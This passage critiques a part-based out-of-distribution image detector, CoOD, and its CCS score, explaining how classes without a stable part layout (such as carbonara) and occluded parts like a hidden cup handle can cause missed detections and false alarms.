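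Some classes have no stable arrangement to compare. Liu and colleagues explain that for such classes the language model usually lists either few parts, which makes CoOD behave like a whole-image detector, or related objects. For carbonara, it lists spaghetti, sauce, marinara, bolognese and plate. Marinara and bolognese are different sauces from carbonara, and the spaghetti can lie on the plate in any pattern. Liu and colleagues argue that the effect on CCS is limited, since CoOD still beats the other detectors on ImageNet as a whole. But an average over 1,000 classes could hide many false alarms on a few of them.

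Hidden parts can cause both missed detections and false alarms. If a hand covers the cup's handle and the detector leaves the handle out, the other three points in the example fit any reference perfectly, so CCS can no longer detect a wrong arrangement. If the activation map marks a finger as the handle instead, the detector compares the finger's position with that of a real handle and may reject an ordinary cup.
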